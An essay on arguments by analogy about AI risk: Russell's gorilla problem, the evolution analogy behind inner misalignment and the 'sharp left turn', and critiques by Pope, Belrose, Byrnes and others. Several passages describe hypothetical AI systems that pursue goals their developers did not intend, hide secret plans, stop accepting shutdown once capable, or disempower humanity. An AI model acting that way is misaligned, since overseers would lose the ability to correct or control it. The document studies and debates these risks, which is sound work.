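# Arguments by analogy about AI risk: evolution, nuclear weapons and their critics

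## How an argument by analogy works and how to test one

Arguments by analogy about AI risk draw conclusions about advanced artificial intelligence from familiar cases. No machine yet surpasses humans at everything, so both people who worry about such machines and people who don't look for comparable cases in the past. They usually choose the evolution of the human mind or the arrival of nuclear weapons, and opposing sides often interpret the same case differently. Philosophers since Aristotle have tried to say when such reasoning is good, and psychologists have run experiments on how people arrive at it. Both literatures developed around physics, law and puzzle-solving, but their tests apply fairly well to AI.

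### The form of the argument

An argument by analogy uses a familiar case, the source, to draw a conclusion about an unfamiliar one, the target. The source resembles the target in certain known respects and has some further feature, so the target may have that feature too, or one like it. The conclusion can be false even if all the premises are true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives the example of Thomas Reid, who noted in 1785 that other planets orbit the sun as Earth does, that several have moons and that all turn on an axis. Reid thought it "not unreasonable" to suppose that living creatures inhabit them.

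Mary Hesse, a philosopher of science, laid such arguments out in 1966 as a table with two columns. The philosopher Paul Bartha (2015), in *Analogy in the natural sciences*, reproduces her simplest one, which someone might draw up when wondering whether humans live on the moon:

| Earth (source) | Moon (target) |
|---|---|
| spherical | spherical |
| atmosphere | no atmosphere |
| humans | ? |

In Hesse's terms, horizontal relations run across a row and are the similarities and differences between the two cases. Vertical relations run down a column and connect features within one case, as breathing connects Earth's atmosphere to its humans. She took her terms for the entries from John Maynard Keynes. Known similarities form the positive analogy, known differences form the negative analogy, and whatever is still unsettled, including the feature at issue, forms the neutral analogy. In this table,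 the difference in atmosphere completely outweighs the similarity in shape, because humans need air but don't benefit from a planet being round.

Counting shared properties is a bad way to test an analogy, though John Stuart Mill came close to recommending it. On Mill's view, two things that agree in nine properties out of ten have a nine-in-ten chance of agreeing in the next. But there is no settled way to count properties, and whoever makes the argument also chooses which ones to list. Peter Achinstein pointed out a worse problem in 1964, which is that a perfect formal match can have no bearing on the conclusion. Among swans, "has the same colour as" has the same logical properties as "is congruent with" among line segments. Everything bears the relation to itself, the relation runs both ways, and if it holds between A and B and between B and C, it holds between A and C. Swans of one colour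 tend to gather in groups, but it would be absurd to conclude that congruent line segments do too.

### What makes a similarity count

Hesse set three conditions for an acceptable argument:

1. The two cases must share observable properties.
2. The vertical relations in the source must be causal.
3. The known differences must not include any essential property or causal relation of the source.

Hesse's three conditions are all roughly right but too strict. Mathematicians reason by analogy about objects that have no observable properties. In 1749, Benjamin Franklin listed twelve features that lightning shares with electricity in the laboratory, including the sulphurous smell, and predicted that pointed metal rods would attract lightning too. He knew of no causal link between those features and the attraction to metal points, only a strong correlation. The third condition does explain why physicists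 stopped treating heat as a fluid once they learned that heat is not conserved. But a property is essential only relative to a particular conclusion, and Hesse applied the condition to the comparison as a whole.

Bartha instead proposes two conditions. The first, prior association, requires a clear link within the source between the features the two cases share and the feature one wants to infer. The second, potential for generalization, requires reason to think the same kind of link could hold in the target. The argument fails if there is a critical disanalogy, a difference that removes something the link depends on, but other differences don't matter, however many there are.

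In geometry, for example, the square has the largest area of all rectangles with a given perimeter. By analogy, the cube should have the largest volume of all boxes with a given surface area. The prior association here is a proof, and a short one uses the fact that two numbers with a fixed sum have their largest product when they are equal. That step has a counterpart in three dimensions, because three numbers with a fixed sum also have their largest product when they are equal. The areas of a box's three different faces have a fixed sum, and their product is the square of the volume, so the cube has the largest volume. Rectangles and boxes differ in many ways that don't affect this step.

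John Norton doubts that any such scheme can work in general. In *The Material Theory of Induction* he argues that each analogical inference rests on some local fact about the cases being compared, and that no universal rule separates good ones from bad. His best example is Galileo's discovery of mountains on the moon. Through his telescope, Galileo saw points of light in the moon's dark part, ahead of the advancing edge of sunlight. They grew until they joined it, and he inferred that they were mountain tops, which on Earth also catch the sun before the plains do. Some first appeared more than a twentieth of the moon's diameter ahead of the edge, which by simple geometry implied mountains up to four miles high. Norton argues that Earth hardly matters to this inference. It is justified because straight rays of sunlight cast the shadows in both places, and Galileo could just as well have used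 a face turning towards a lantern. Norton also lists analogies that had a causal link in the source and still misled people. Sound and water waves need a medium, so physicists assumed that light needed one too, the ether. On his view, anyone who doubts an analogy should study the target.

Bartha (2020), in *Norton's material theory of analogy*, accepts that no universal rule exists but thinks Norton has described only one kind of case. Some nineteenth-century physicists guessed that atoms emit light at discrete frequencies for much the same reason that a tuning fork sounds particular notes, and they searched for whole-number ratios among those frequencies. They had no independent evidence that atoms behave like tuning forks, since that was the question they were investigating. The guess was wrong but reasonable to test. Most arguments about future AI are in the same position, because the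 parties dispute the fact that would unite the two cases. Still, Norton's advice is easier to follow now that there are capable AI systems to examine.

How much an analogy can establish also depends on what "plausible" means. It can mean that a claim is worth investigating or, more strongly, that it has some degree of probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes the two, and Bartha's general defence of analogical reasoning covers only the weaker sense. Darwin wrote in 1860 that the analogy with domestic breeding made natural selection probable only "in some very slight degree", and then asked whether the hypothesis explained a large number of facts. In a debate about catastrophe, it is easy to show that something deserves study and then talk as if one had shown it to be likely.

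### How people find analogies, and what the analogies do to them

According to the psychologist Dedre Gentner's structure-mapping theory, people match two cases by the relations among their parts, even when the parts look nothing alike. Her *Analogical Reasoning, Psychology of* gives an example in which readers learn that Lassie the dog rescued Timmy because she loves him, that Lassie has brown eyes, and that Timmy rescued Fluffy. Readers infer that Timmy loves Fluffy but nothing about Timmy's eyes. People favour whole systems of relations that a higher-order relation, such as cause, connects, and Gentner calls this preference systematicity.

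Experiments support systematicity as a description of how people reason by analogy, but it is a poor test of whether their conclusions are right. Suppose someone argues that simple life may exist on Mars because microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes. Present-day Mars is bitterly cold, so it resembles Antarctica more closely than the warmer Mars of 3.5 billion years ago did. But cold hinders life, so the closer match gives the weaker argument. To see this, we have to know whether a shared feature helps or hurts, which the structure of the analogy alone doesn't show.

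Keith Holyoak and Paul Thagard added two constraints to the structural one. The semantic constraint reflects how similar people judge the individual items to be, and the pragmatic constraint reflects the reasoner's purpose in using the analogy. All three influence the mapping, but none is a fixed rule. The pragmatic constraint deserves some suspicion in policy arguments. Gentner remarks that where people disagree about the facts, as in politics, relevance to their goals may matter more to them than factual correctness.

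The best-known experiments on using analogies are in Gick and Holyoak's *Analogical Problem Solving* (1980). They asked students how to treat a stomach tumour that no surgeon can remove. A ray strong enough to destroy the tumour will also destroy the healthy tissue in its path, and a weaker ray will harm neither. The solution is to aim several weak rays from different directions so that they meet at the tumour. Before seeing the problem, some students read about a general who must capture a fortress. A large force would set off the mines on every road, so he sends small groups down many roads at once. Others read a version in which the general splits his army the same way, but for a parade. Both groups heard that the story might contain hints. Counting partial answers, 76% of those who read the attack story found the solution, against 49% of those who read the parade story and 8% of those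 who read neither.

In another of their experiments, students memorized the attack story along with two irrelevant ones, supposedly as a test of recall. Given a hint that one of the stories might help, 11 of 12 solved the tumour problem, compared with 3 of 15 without the hint. The groups were small, but Bauernschmidt later replicated the benefit of the hint in *Analogical problem solving and prospective memory*. People seem to use an analogy readily once somebody points it out, but otherwise to overlook it unless it resembles the problem on the surface. *Analogy* (Gentner, 2025) describes a study in which participants had to argue for a course of action and could draw on films they had seen, such as *Jurassic Park*. 70% used the film when the scenario resembled it superficially, compared with 30% when only the deeper relations matched.

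The stories also made students less likely to think of some other solutions, though this result is less often reported. Among students who read no story, 28% suggested protecting the healthy tissue in some way, for instance by making it less sensitive to the rays. Only 2% of those who read the attack story did. Students can also carry over an analogy that leads to a bad solution. When Gick and Holyoak let students solve the general's problem themselves, some had him send small groups one after another down a single road. Of those students, 42% went on to suggest spreading the rays out over time, compared with 14% of the rest. That cannot work, because the rays would still affect tumour and healthy tissue equally. If readers of AI arguments behave at all like these students, whoever supplies the comparison also narrows what those readers go on to consider.

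Before any mapping can start, somebody has to describe the source. Copycat, a computer program by Douglas Hofstadter and Melanie Mitchell, uses strings of letters to show how different descriptions of the same material lead to different analogies. If *abc* changes to *abd*, what should *ijk* change to? Most people answer *ijl*, having described the change as "replace the last letter with its successor". Someone who described it as "replace the last letter with *d*" would answer *ijd*. The string *xyz* is harder, because the program's alphabet does not wrap around and *z* has no successor. *Synopsis of the workshop on humor and cognition* (2013) describes how some people solve this. They notice that *xyz* is at the end of the alphabet just as *abc* is at the beginning, so they swap "last letter" for "first letter" and "successor" for "predecessor", and answer *wyz*. *Abstraction and Analogy-Making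 in Artificial Intelligence* (2021) calls such a substitution conceptual slippage.

### A worked example: the gorilla problem

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, uses gorillas to explain why he worries about machines more intelligent than people. "Their species has essentially no future beyond that which we deign to allow," he says in a profile in the NZ Herald, and he does not want humans to end up in a similar position. Set out in Hesse's manner, the argument looks something like this:

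| Gorillas and humans (source) | Humans and advanced AI (target) | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Humans are more intelligent than gorillas | Machines become more intelligent than humans | similarity, by assumption |
| Both depend on the same land and resources | Both depend on the same land and resources | similarity |
| No gorilla designed or trained a human | Humans design and train the machines | difference |
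| Humans mostly pursue ends unrelated to gorillas | The machines' ends are unknown | unsettled |
| Humans decide what becomes of gorillas | Machines decide what becomes of humans? | the inference |

The first thing to test is the prior association, which here is the link between human intelligence and human control over the gorillas' fate. Intelligence alone surely doesn't explain that control. An unarmed person alone in a forest controls very little. Whether gorillas live or die depends on rifles, farms and conservation laws, which took many people many generations to produce, and some critics credit accumulated culture more than individual brainpower. The link is believable if "intelligence" means something wider, namely a group's ability to change the world to suit itself. But the analogy then requires more of machines. They would need to act in the world, with access to resources and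 probably in large numbers, and a system that merely outscored people on tests would not qualify.

The difference in design is harder to dismiss. If gorillas had successfully bred early humans for devotion to gorillas, human superiority would have been very good for them. Their plight therefore depends on human indifference as well as human power, and their lack of any say over human motives helps explain the indifference. Under Bartha's test, the difference in design may therefore be a critical disanalogy. Russell's own remedy relies on this difference, since he proposes building machines that are uncertain about their true objective, which he expects would make them more controllable and deferential. But he proposes this because people find it so hard to specify objectives completely and correctly. The disanalogy defeats the argument only to the extent that designers can give machines the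 right motives.

Whether they can depends on how engineers train neural networks. They use gradient descent rather than writing a network's behaviour line by line. This method measures the network's error on a task, adjusts its internal numbers slightly to reduce that error, and repeats this a huge number of times. The resulting network may perform well and still pursue goals its developers did not intend, which researchers call misalignment. One way this could happen is if gradient descent, an outer optimizer that keeps whatever scores well, produces a network that itself seeks goals or learns. That network is an inner optimizer, and its goals need not match what the score rewards.

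The gorilla problem therefore supports only a conditional claim. If machines come to exceed humanity in their power to shape the world, and if their makers cannot settle what they pursue, humans could depend on the machines' choices much as gorillas depend on ours. This claim is worth investigating, but the analogy gives no probability for it because it rests on a single source case. The gorilla case also provides no evidence about whether makers can settle what their machines pursue. That requires a case in which an outer optimizer shaped a mind, and people usually cite natural selection's shaping of humans.

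## The case that human evolution is a warning about AI

As far as anyone knows, natural selection is the only process that has ever produced minds able to do science. People who worry about AI take two warnings from it. The warning about goals is that humans don't want what selection favoured in their ancestors, so an AI may not want what its training rewarded. The warning about timing is that humans quickly became capable of new things such as spaceflight, but what they wanted came no closer to what selection favoured, so an AI's good behaviour may fail just as the AI becomes powerful. Writers often treat the two as one warning, but a reader can accept the one about goals and reject the one about timing.

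### The argument about goals

The argument about goals compares what people want with inclusive genetic fitness, a measure of how well an organism spreads its genes that also counts the copies its relatives carry. Its best-known proponents are Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the co-founder and the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In their terms it runs roughly like this:

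1. Natural selection shaped our ancestors for inclusive genetic fitness and nothing else.
2. It produced people who want food, sex, friendship and much besides, but hardly ever fitness itself. Once they could, they invented contraception and calorie-free sweeteners.
3. AI training resembles natural selection in keeping whatever behaves well, without choosing the goals behind the behaviour.
4. So an AI that behaves well in training may have goals its developers did not intend, and may act on them when it gets options that training never offered.

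Yudkowsky gave an early version of the argument in *Thou Art Godshatter* (2007). Nobody had an explicit concept of inclusive genetic fitness before the twentieth century, so no ancestral brain could aim at it. But genes could build brains that found certain things rewarding. An animal that likes apples doesn't need to work out that sugar in autumn becomes fat for the winter and then offspring the next summer. When human ancestors became able to plan, they planned how to get the things they already found rewarding, which was a far smaller change than rebuilding the brain around fitness. Yudkowsky was glad of the result, since the "thousand shards of desire" include love and music. But he explained it mainly by evolution being "stupid in an absolute sense", meaning that it cannot redesign a brain the way a programmer reworks code. He wrote that a human engineer would simply have declared the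 goal. Human engineers build AI, so this explanation doesn't obviously carry over.

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues gave a more general explanation in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019). They call the outer optimizer the base optimizer and the inner one the mesa-optimizer. The inner optimizer's goal affects its score only through its behaviour, so two goals that lead to the same behaviour get the same score. Suppose an AI learns to find the door in a series of mazes where every door happens to be red. The goals "reach the door" and "reach something red" earn identical scores. If the AI then enters a maze with a blue door and some red objects that aren't doors, it may navigate competently to a red object instead of the door.

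Hubinger and colleagues also explain why selection might favour a stand-in for the real objective. A child who cared only about spreading its genes would have to know that a stubbed toe slightly lowers its chances of reproducing twenty years later, whereas a child who dislikes pain just avoids stubbing its toe. Early humans would also have needed an inborn model of DNA, because they could not see or hear any evidence of it. Machine learning seems to differ because gradient descent adjusts the network itself, while natural selection shapes a brain only indirectly, through DNA. A language model is also trained on a great deal of text about what its makers want, and early humans had no comparable source of information.

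Yudkowsky and Soares made the argument for a general audience in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), their main example is sucralose. Seeking out energy-rich food helped prehistoric people survive, and natural selection produced that behavior by making sugar taste good. People now make sucralose, which tastes sweet but contains no energy. Companies similarly train AIs on signs of human approval, and an AI with enough control over its surroundings might find that drugging people makes them look happiest. Or it might have a stranger preference, as far removed from human flourishing as sucralose is from sugar.

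### The sharp left turn

Soares described the sharp left turn in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022). He means a point at which an AI masters many new fields, such as physics, bioengineering and psychology, while its alignment, its pursuit of the goals its developers intended, fails to keep up. The steps are:

1. Human abilities spread far beyond anything selection had tested. People reached the moon without many generations in which the worst rocket engineers died off.
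2. Human wants did not move towards fitness when people became able to reason about it. They invented condoms instead.
3. An AI's abilities will at some point spread in the same way, because many different tasks teach the same lessons about accurate and useful thinking.
4. Nothing comparable pulls the AI's goals towards the ones its developers intended.
5. So the abilities will carry over to new situations and the alignment will not.

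Yudkowsky explains the asymmetry in *AGI Ruin* (2022), his list of reasons for pessimism. When a system has a false belief, "reality hits back": its predictions fail, and gradient descent corrects whatever produced them. But if its goal agrees with the training score on every case it meets in training and differs only elsewhere, it makes no mistake that training could correct. Any capable mind would hold much the same true beliefs about chemistry, but its goals could vary without limit.

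Soares adds that an AI with almost any goal has a reason to avoid being shut down, so better reasoning would tend to undermine the restraints it learned earlier. His argument requires scientific ability and determined goal-seeking to emerge at about the same time. A commenter on his post questioned this with another analogy. Before the industrial revolution, someone might have argued that matter and energy are fundamentally the same, so people who could harness superhuman amounts of energy would soon create superhuman amounts of matter. They are equivalent, but making even a person-sized pile of matter takes far more energy than humans can generate. Similarly, skill at science and resistance to shutdown could be fundamentally related and still emerge at very different times.

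Soares imagines a company that trains an AI in video games, gets it to accept shutdown and answer moral questions well, and concludes that alignment was easy. Then the AI's abilities leap, and it stops accepting shutdown. He therefore thinks good answers to moral questions are little evidence either way. He admits that this is inconvenient, because people who doubt him now will probably keep doubting him until it is too late. A technical understanding of intelligence could change his mind, as could AI passing certain thresholds of ability without such a left turn. But he didn't say which thresholds, so it is hard to test his prediction against the AI systems of 2026.

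### What depends on evolution

The central step of the argument about goals doesn't depend on evolution. One commenter on *The Evolution Argument Sucks*, a post attacking the analogy, argues in general terms that adjusting a very complicated system until its training error is low doesn't reveal how it achieves that low error, so nobody can infer much about what it will do in unfamiliar situations without studying it further. The red doors example illustrates the same point. Evolution adds an actual case involving minds that can plan.

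The argument for an asymmetry between beliefs and goals also works without evolution, but the claim that the left turn will be sudden depends mostly on the evolutionary analogy. When people tell Soares that progress will be gradual, he replies that it was not gradual in the one real example of developing intelligence. Humans appeared and soon outperformed every other animal in airspeed, altitude and carrying capacity. Some critics attribute this to the invention of culture, which AI systems already draw on, and Quintin Pope rejects the inference altogether in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*. If the critics are right, an AI's goals could still differ from the intended ones, but the difference would probably appear gradually, and developers would have some chance to correct it.

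### Can happen, tends to happen, will almost certainly happen

The most modest conclusion is that a process selecting for one thing *can* produce a mind that wants another. One case is enough to show this. Even *The Evolution Argument Sucks* accepts this conclusion, but calls it about the strongest that evolution can support. Hubinger and colleagues claimed little more, calling evolution an "evocative analogy" and, to some extent, an existence proof. They didn't expect the analogy to survive intense scrutiny.

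Showing that this *tends* to happen requires a reason that covers most systems. Hubinger and colleagues offer one that doesn't depend on evolution. When many objectives would do equally well in training, most of the inner optimizers that do well will have a wrong one, because there are more wrong ones. That doesn't settle how likely a wrong one is, since training might happen to favour the intended goal. They expect training to favour a wrong one instead, because some stand-in for the intended goal will usually be simpler to encode, but they say that no complete theory exists. They also leave open how often networks become optimizers.

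Yudkowsky and Soares draw the strongest conclusion. AI Frontiers summarizes them as arguing that developers "will almost certainly fail" to give an AI drives that stay aligned with human well-being outside training. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) quotes their book's thesis that if anybody builds a superintelligence with anything like current methods, "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die". Neither Yudkowsky nor Soares thinks alignment is impossible. Yudkowsky writes in *AGI Ruin* that science could manage it with a hundred years and unlimited retries, but that people will have neither. Their near-certainty therefore depends on further claims about time, retries and the AI's power, and human evolution is not evidence for any of these. As a commenter on Soares's post observed, every workable way of aligning an AI will exploit some difference between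 AI development and evolution. The human example alone therefore can't show which proposals would fail.

Kaj Sotala, who criticized the analogy in *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* (2023), also accepts the modest conclusion. He objects to the claim that history shows AI will go catastrophically wrong by default. One of his readers replied that the modest version was the whole argument and was sufficient. It may be reason enough to worry, but it doesn't provide an estimate of how likely a catastrophe is.

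### Are humans misaligned with evolution?

This argument depends on humans having departed from what selection favoured. Jacob Cannell denies that they have in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* (2023). Judging by results, he estimates that humans have done more than ten thousand times better than a typical great ape species. He adds that if intelligence regularly made species lose interest in reproducing, there should be ruins left by intelligent animals that died out, but nobody has found any. Katja Grace reaches a similar view in *Have we really forsaken natural selection?* (2024). She takes natural selection to favour whatever tends to exist, and humans seem to her "weirdly aligned" with it because they might spread across the galaxies.

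But selection within a species doesn't favour large numbers as such. In a reply to Cannell, a critic writing as TekhneMakre describes a gene that helps its carriers reproduce slightly more than their neighbours but slightly lowers everyone's reproduction. Where the environment can support only a limited number of animals, that gene spreads to the whole species, even if the species then dies out. Cannell answers that species also compete with each other, and that humans score highly on any sensible measure.

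Even so, the size of the human population may not be good evidence of what humans want. As a commenter pointed out to Grace, survival and expansion help with nearly any goal a creature might have. Developers could be optimistic if they wanted an AI only to survive and spread, but they want it to care about something more particular. The fact that humans have filled the planet doesn't show that such a goal gets passed on.

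The better evidence for Cannell's side is that many people want descendants. Sotala cites a 2022 survey in which 78% of respondents had children or wanted them. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* goes further, arguing that most people want a future full of people like themselves. Yudkowsky and Soares have replied that hardly anyone cares about genes specifically, but the post counters that passing on one's traits amounts to spreading one's genes. Selection favours inherited traits, so copying a DNA molecule without making new individuals would achieve nothing.

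In *Are humans misaligned with evolution?* (2023), a dialogue with TekhneMakre, Cannell mentions men who have committed felonies to father more children through sperm donation, and TekhneMakre replies that few men are keen to donate at all. Neither observation is strong evidence. In *Adaptiveness and Adaptation* (1990), the anthropologist Donald Symons warns against treating fitness as the number of offspring a person happens to have. Selection acts when a difference in design causes a difference in reproduction, so the useful evidence is about how human motivation works.

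Soares has the stronger case on that question. In *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* (2022), he asks readers whether they would let someone replace their enjoyment of beautiful scenery with a calculation that served their fitness better, and whether they would stop loving their children if the children gave up their genomes and moved to silicon. Hardly anyone would say yes to either. Evolutionary psychologists have taken much the same view since the late 1980s, when Leda Cosmides and John Tooby described the mind as a set of adaptations to particular problems such as finding food and mates. Soares separates this view from the more disputed claim that the future would go badly if an AI valued goodness only as much as people value fitness.

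Sotala objects that evolution was never selecting for fitness. In his example, a breeder who likes pale moths lets all the palest ones breed but only some of the others. Each copy of the gene for paleness then leaves 45 copies on average, and each copy of the gene for darkness leaves 32.5. Those numbers are the fitnesses of the two genes, and they measure how strongly the breeder favours paleness. It would be odd to say the breeder was selecting for fitness, because the gene for any trait the breeder favoured would have come out fitter.

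The traits that natural selection favours keep changing. England's peppered moths grew darker when soot blackened the cities and paler again when the pollution cleared. On Sotala's account, selection gave people many separate desires, including a desire for children, and people still act on all of them. The link between sex and surviving children was also unreliable before contraception. Among the Ayoreo foragers of Bolivia, 54 of the 141 births during one period of fieldwork ended in infanticide. Sotala concludes that an AI whose training consistently rewarded one thing might pursue it more faithfully than humans have pursued anything.

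One reply to him is that causation runs in opposite directions in the two moth cases. The breeder's taste decides which moths reproduce, whereas in the wild a colour spreads because it helps moths survive and reproduce. Similarly, a Go program in training drops tactics once its opponents learn to counter them, but it is still rewarded for winning. This reply seems right, but it doesn't show that evolution has a definite goal. By the end of the dialogue with Cannell, TekhneMakre had also come to doubt that evolution has a utility function, a consistent ranking of outcomes, for humans to be misaligned with. The modest conclusion requires only that people don't pursue fitness for its own sake, and they plainly don't. But there is no definite answer to how far they have strayed from it, so the human case can't be used to estimate how far an AI would stray.

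Steven Byrnes (2025), in *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, avoids the problem by inventing a designer, Ev. She built humans 100,000 years ago to have high fitness, gave them drives that worked well in the Africa of the time, and left. When she returns, she finds ice cream, hormonal birth control and people taking Ozempic because they dislike the hunger she gave them. Byrnes's point is that she is surprised, even though she designed every drive herself, and that AI developers might be surprised in the same way. He doesn't think it matters whether she is pleased, since anyone can make up a goal for her. Developers, however, can watch their systems, test them and intervene, which Ev never did in those 100,000 years.

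## The case against the evolution analogy, and what trained models show

Most critics of the evolution analogy accept that people don't pursue fitness for its own sake, but they think this is weak evidence about AI because natural selection and AI training work so differently. Pope gave a detailed version of this argument in April 2023. Later that year he and Nora Belrose, another AI researcher, argued that developers can control an AI far more closely than anyone can control a person.

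### Culture as the cause of the human jump

Pope's main target is the sharp left turn, the predicted point at which an AI's abilities outrun its alignment. The prediction relies on how quickly humans overtook other animals, and Pope explains their speed by what happens to learning at death. In most species, he says, the cycle goes like this:

1. A generation is born, and its members learn throughout their lives.
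2. They die, and everything they learned dies with them.
3. Differences in reproduction slightly change the species' genes.

Humans teach some of what they know to the next generation, so their knowledge accumulates. Pope supposes that a brain adjusts itself twice a second. Over a 20-year generation that makes about 1.2 billion adjustments, while natural selection makes one. If people pass on only one ten-thousandth of what they learn, culture still advances roughly 100,000 times faster than genes do. These inputs are guesses, and the estimate depends on counting one brain adjustment as equal to one round of selection. But even if people passed on only a millionth of what they learn, culture would still advance about a thousand times faster.

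On this account, brains improved smoothly, but the improvement mattered little until culture let people keep what they learned.

AI developers have no comparable waste to eliminate. They put most of their computing power into one large training run, not into millions of small ones whose results they delete. Each new model does start from scratch, but it uses so much more computing power than the last one that even perfect reuse of the old work would not help much. To repeat the human jump for the same reasons, Pope says, a developer would have to do three things:

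1. Deliberately create an inner optimizer whose own training objective doesn't mention human values.
2. Give it about a billion times more optimization power than the outer optimizer has.
3. Let it run with no supervision or intervention from the outer optimizer.

Pope compares evolution to a car company whose cars explode because it uses landmines as hubcaps. Other manufacturers may also have to worry about fires, but they have nothing to learn from that company. In Bartha's terms, he is claiming a critical disanalogy.

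Pope's argument works only if he is right about what caused the jump. Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, thinks nobody understands the cause well enough. Many animals pass on more than genes, for instance by letting their young imitate them. In two regions of the monkey cortex, about 10% of neurons fire both when the monkey acts and when it watches another do the same thing. Kulveit takes this as a sign that monkeys already had plenty of capacity for imitation, and finds it suspicious that they would have missed such a large benefit. He suggests that culture was instead a second evolutionary search, in which ideas competed and spread. Such a search might begin only when somebody stumbles on the right first idea, which would make sudden jumps more likely. One reader objected that imitation conveys far less than speech, since it doesn't explain why something works. That is a reasonable defence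 of Pope, but his argument needs his explanation to be close to certain. A commenter on Pope's essay also pointed out that farming societies later pulled far ahead of other human groups, even though those groups all had culture already.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, objects to Pope's standard of evidence. He argues that if civilization had developed steadily over millions of years, with people consciously pursuing fitness throughout, everyone would find that reassuring about AI, so the actual history must be at least slightly worrying. He is right, but how worrying it is depends on why the jump happened. If Pope's explanation is correct and doesn't apply to AI, the jump itself gives no further reason to worry. Because of doubts like Kulveit's, it is still some evidence of risk, though probably not much.

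### Generating, selecting and accumulating

Like Pope, Byrnes thinks evolution is a poor model of AI training, but he thinks Pope left out most of what makes culture powerful. In *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* he divides progress into generating and sharing ideas, selecting the good ones, and building on them without limit. Pope's argument concerns how much information people can pass on, and language models already take in vast amounts of human knowledge. Byrnes expects a larger change when AI can also select good ideas and keep building on them.

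His example is a group of mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper. They come out knowing more mathematics, although nobody gave them any new data. Software can check formal proofs, and AI systems can learn from the results, but people developed mathematics for centuries without it. They relied on a sense of whether an idea is coherent, which improves with practice and also works in fields such as economics and military strategy, where no software can check the answer. An AI with the same ability could advance as far beyond our present knowledge as we have advanced beyond ancient Egypt's.

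The disagreement therefore depends partly on whether AI can accumulate knowledge without new human data. When OpenAI's o1 model was new, Byrnes wrote that public models could not do so to any significant degree, because what they worked out in a conversation did not change their permanent knowledge. AI has since produced major new mathematics. This refutes the general claim that models can only repeat what people have written, but it doesn't show how well they can build on their own ideas when nothing external checks the result.

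### Separate training runs

In the argument about goals, the ancestral environment is training and the modern world is what comes afterwards. Pope thinks this is a mistake, because brains keep learning throughout life. Someone who grows up today among supermarkets and phones is a different trained system from an ancient human who grew up on the savannah. Their goals differ, as those of two networks trained on different data might. The difference is therefore not an example of one trained system changing its behaviour in a new environment.

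This weakens the analogy, but it isn't obviously comforting. As Mowshowitz notes, developers also keep training new models on new data with new methods, so the goals of one model may not carry over to the next. Pope also argues in *My objections to “We’re all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”* that evolution could not select against a taste for ice cream before ice cream existed, whereas developers can penalize an AI for behaviour they don't want. But they can penalize only behaviour they foresee or catch, and the original worry was about options the AI never had in training.

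### Adjusting a network directly

In "AI is easy to control", published in late 2023, Pope and Belrose put the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1%. Their main argument, which Byrnes quotes at length in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, compares training an AI to raising a child. Parents rely on role models, rewards and punishments, and most children turn out reasonably kind. If parents could observe and modify everything in a child's brain, they could calculate the exact changes that would produce the behaviour they wanted. Developers can make such changes to a neural network. "When it comes to AIs, we are the innate reward system," Pope and Belrose write. They also expect gradient descent to dismantle any secret plan to kill people, because the network could use the same circuitry to improve its score instead.

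Soares answered in *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”* that having a network's numbers is very different from understanding them. Pope replied that Soares had missed the point, because adjusting a system directly controls it better than rewarding and punishing it from outside, even if the person doing it has no idea how the system works.

That is a real advantage over both evolution and parents. But, as with the red doors, an AI that scores well in training could still behave in many different ways elsewhere. *Some quick thoughts on “AI is easy to control”* adds that being able to read and change a network's numbers doesn't let people control what the network thinks about. Byrnes also doubts the claim about secret plans, at least for an AI that learns the way brains do, because a person can harbour a secret desire for years, through millions of thoughts, without the brain erasing it.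 Belrose replied that their arguments don't depend on future AI resembling a language model, so long as developers can still adjust its circuitry directly.

The two sides also disagree about what the good behaviour of today's models shows about more capable ones. Soares compares today's models to squirrels that reproduce well. Squirrels aren't clever enough to invent birth control, so their record is no evidence about what cleverer squirrels would do. Pope answers that a network can easily learn human values and connect them to its decisions, so it would become aligned before it could destroy civilization. Soares agrees that an AI will understand what people want, but not that it will care. He imagines training an AI to think exactly like the mathematician John von Neumann. It might then reason, as von Neumann would in its place, that it is not human and should work out what it wants before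 helping these strangers.

So people disagree about whether direct evidence now outweighs any analogy. Soares's view that today's good behaviour isn't reassuring also implies that today's bad behaviour shouldn't be very alarming, unless its cause is likely to persist in more capable systems.

### Children and dogs

Pope prefers to compare AI training with within-lifetime learning, though he calls being more informative than evolution a "stupidly low bar". Brains and networks both learn through huge numbers of small adjustments. Shard theory, which Pope and the AI researcher Alex Turner set out in 2022, is an account of how values form this way. When a child drinks juice and enjoys it, the reward strengthens whatever thoughts led to the juice. The child comes to want juice rather than reward itself. Each such learned want is a shard, which influences decisions in situations like the ones that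 formed it, and an adult's values are a large collection of shards. If AI works similarly, a model's values should be at least somewhat related to what its developers rewarded. Consistent with this, Byrnes says he has no wish to take cocaine, however rewarding it would be. He also notes that whole cultures drift towards things that trigger inborn drives more directly, such as video games and social media.

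Yudkowsky had objected to child-rearing comparisons years earlier, in an essay on what he called the detached lever fallacy. He describes a television story in which the heroes capture an alien ship that can pass through asteroids, move its control lever to their own ship, and find that their ship can now do the same. In reality the lever would be useless without the machinery behind it. Loving parenting similarly depends on inborn responses that evolution built into children, and an AI has no such responses unless somebody puts them there.

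Byrnes agrees. He thinks crediting parents with shaping children into kind adults is almost as absurd as crediting them with giving children four-chambered hearts. He suspects the inborn drives behind compassion would fill hundreds of lines of code, and says nobody knows what those drives are. Pope and Belrose can reply that developers don't need to copy these drives, because they can reward kindness directly. But then the fact that most children turn out well is no longer much evidence for their case.

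In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, alignment researcher Paul Christiano suggests that animal breeding is a closer match to AI training than natural selection is, because developers can deliberately shape training. He thinks humans bred for friendliness and for accepting correction would quite likely stay friendly across the present range of human behaviour. If the smartest of the friendly humans carefully ran the breeding, the process might break down only at abilities far beyond those of current humans. His conclusion is tentative, and he still thinks AI has a good chance of disempowering humanity.

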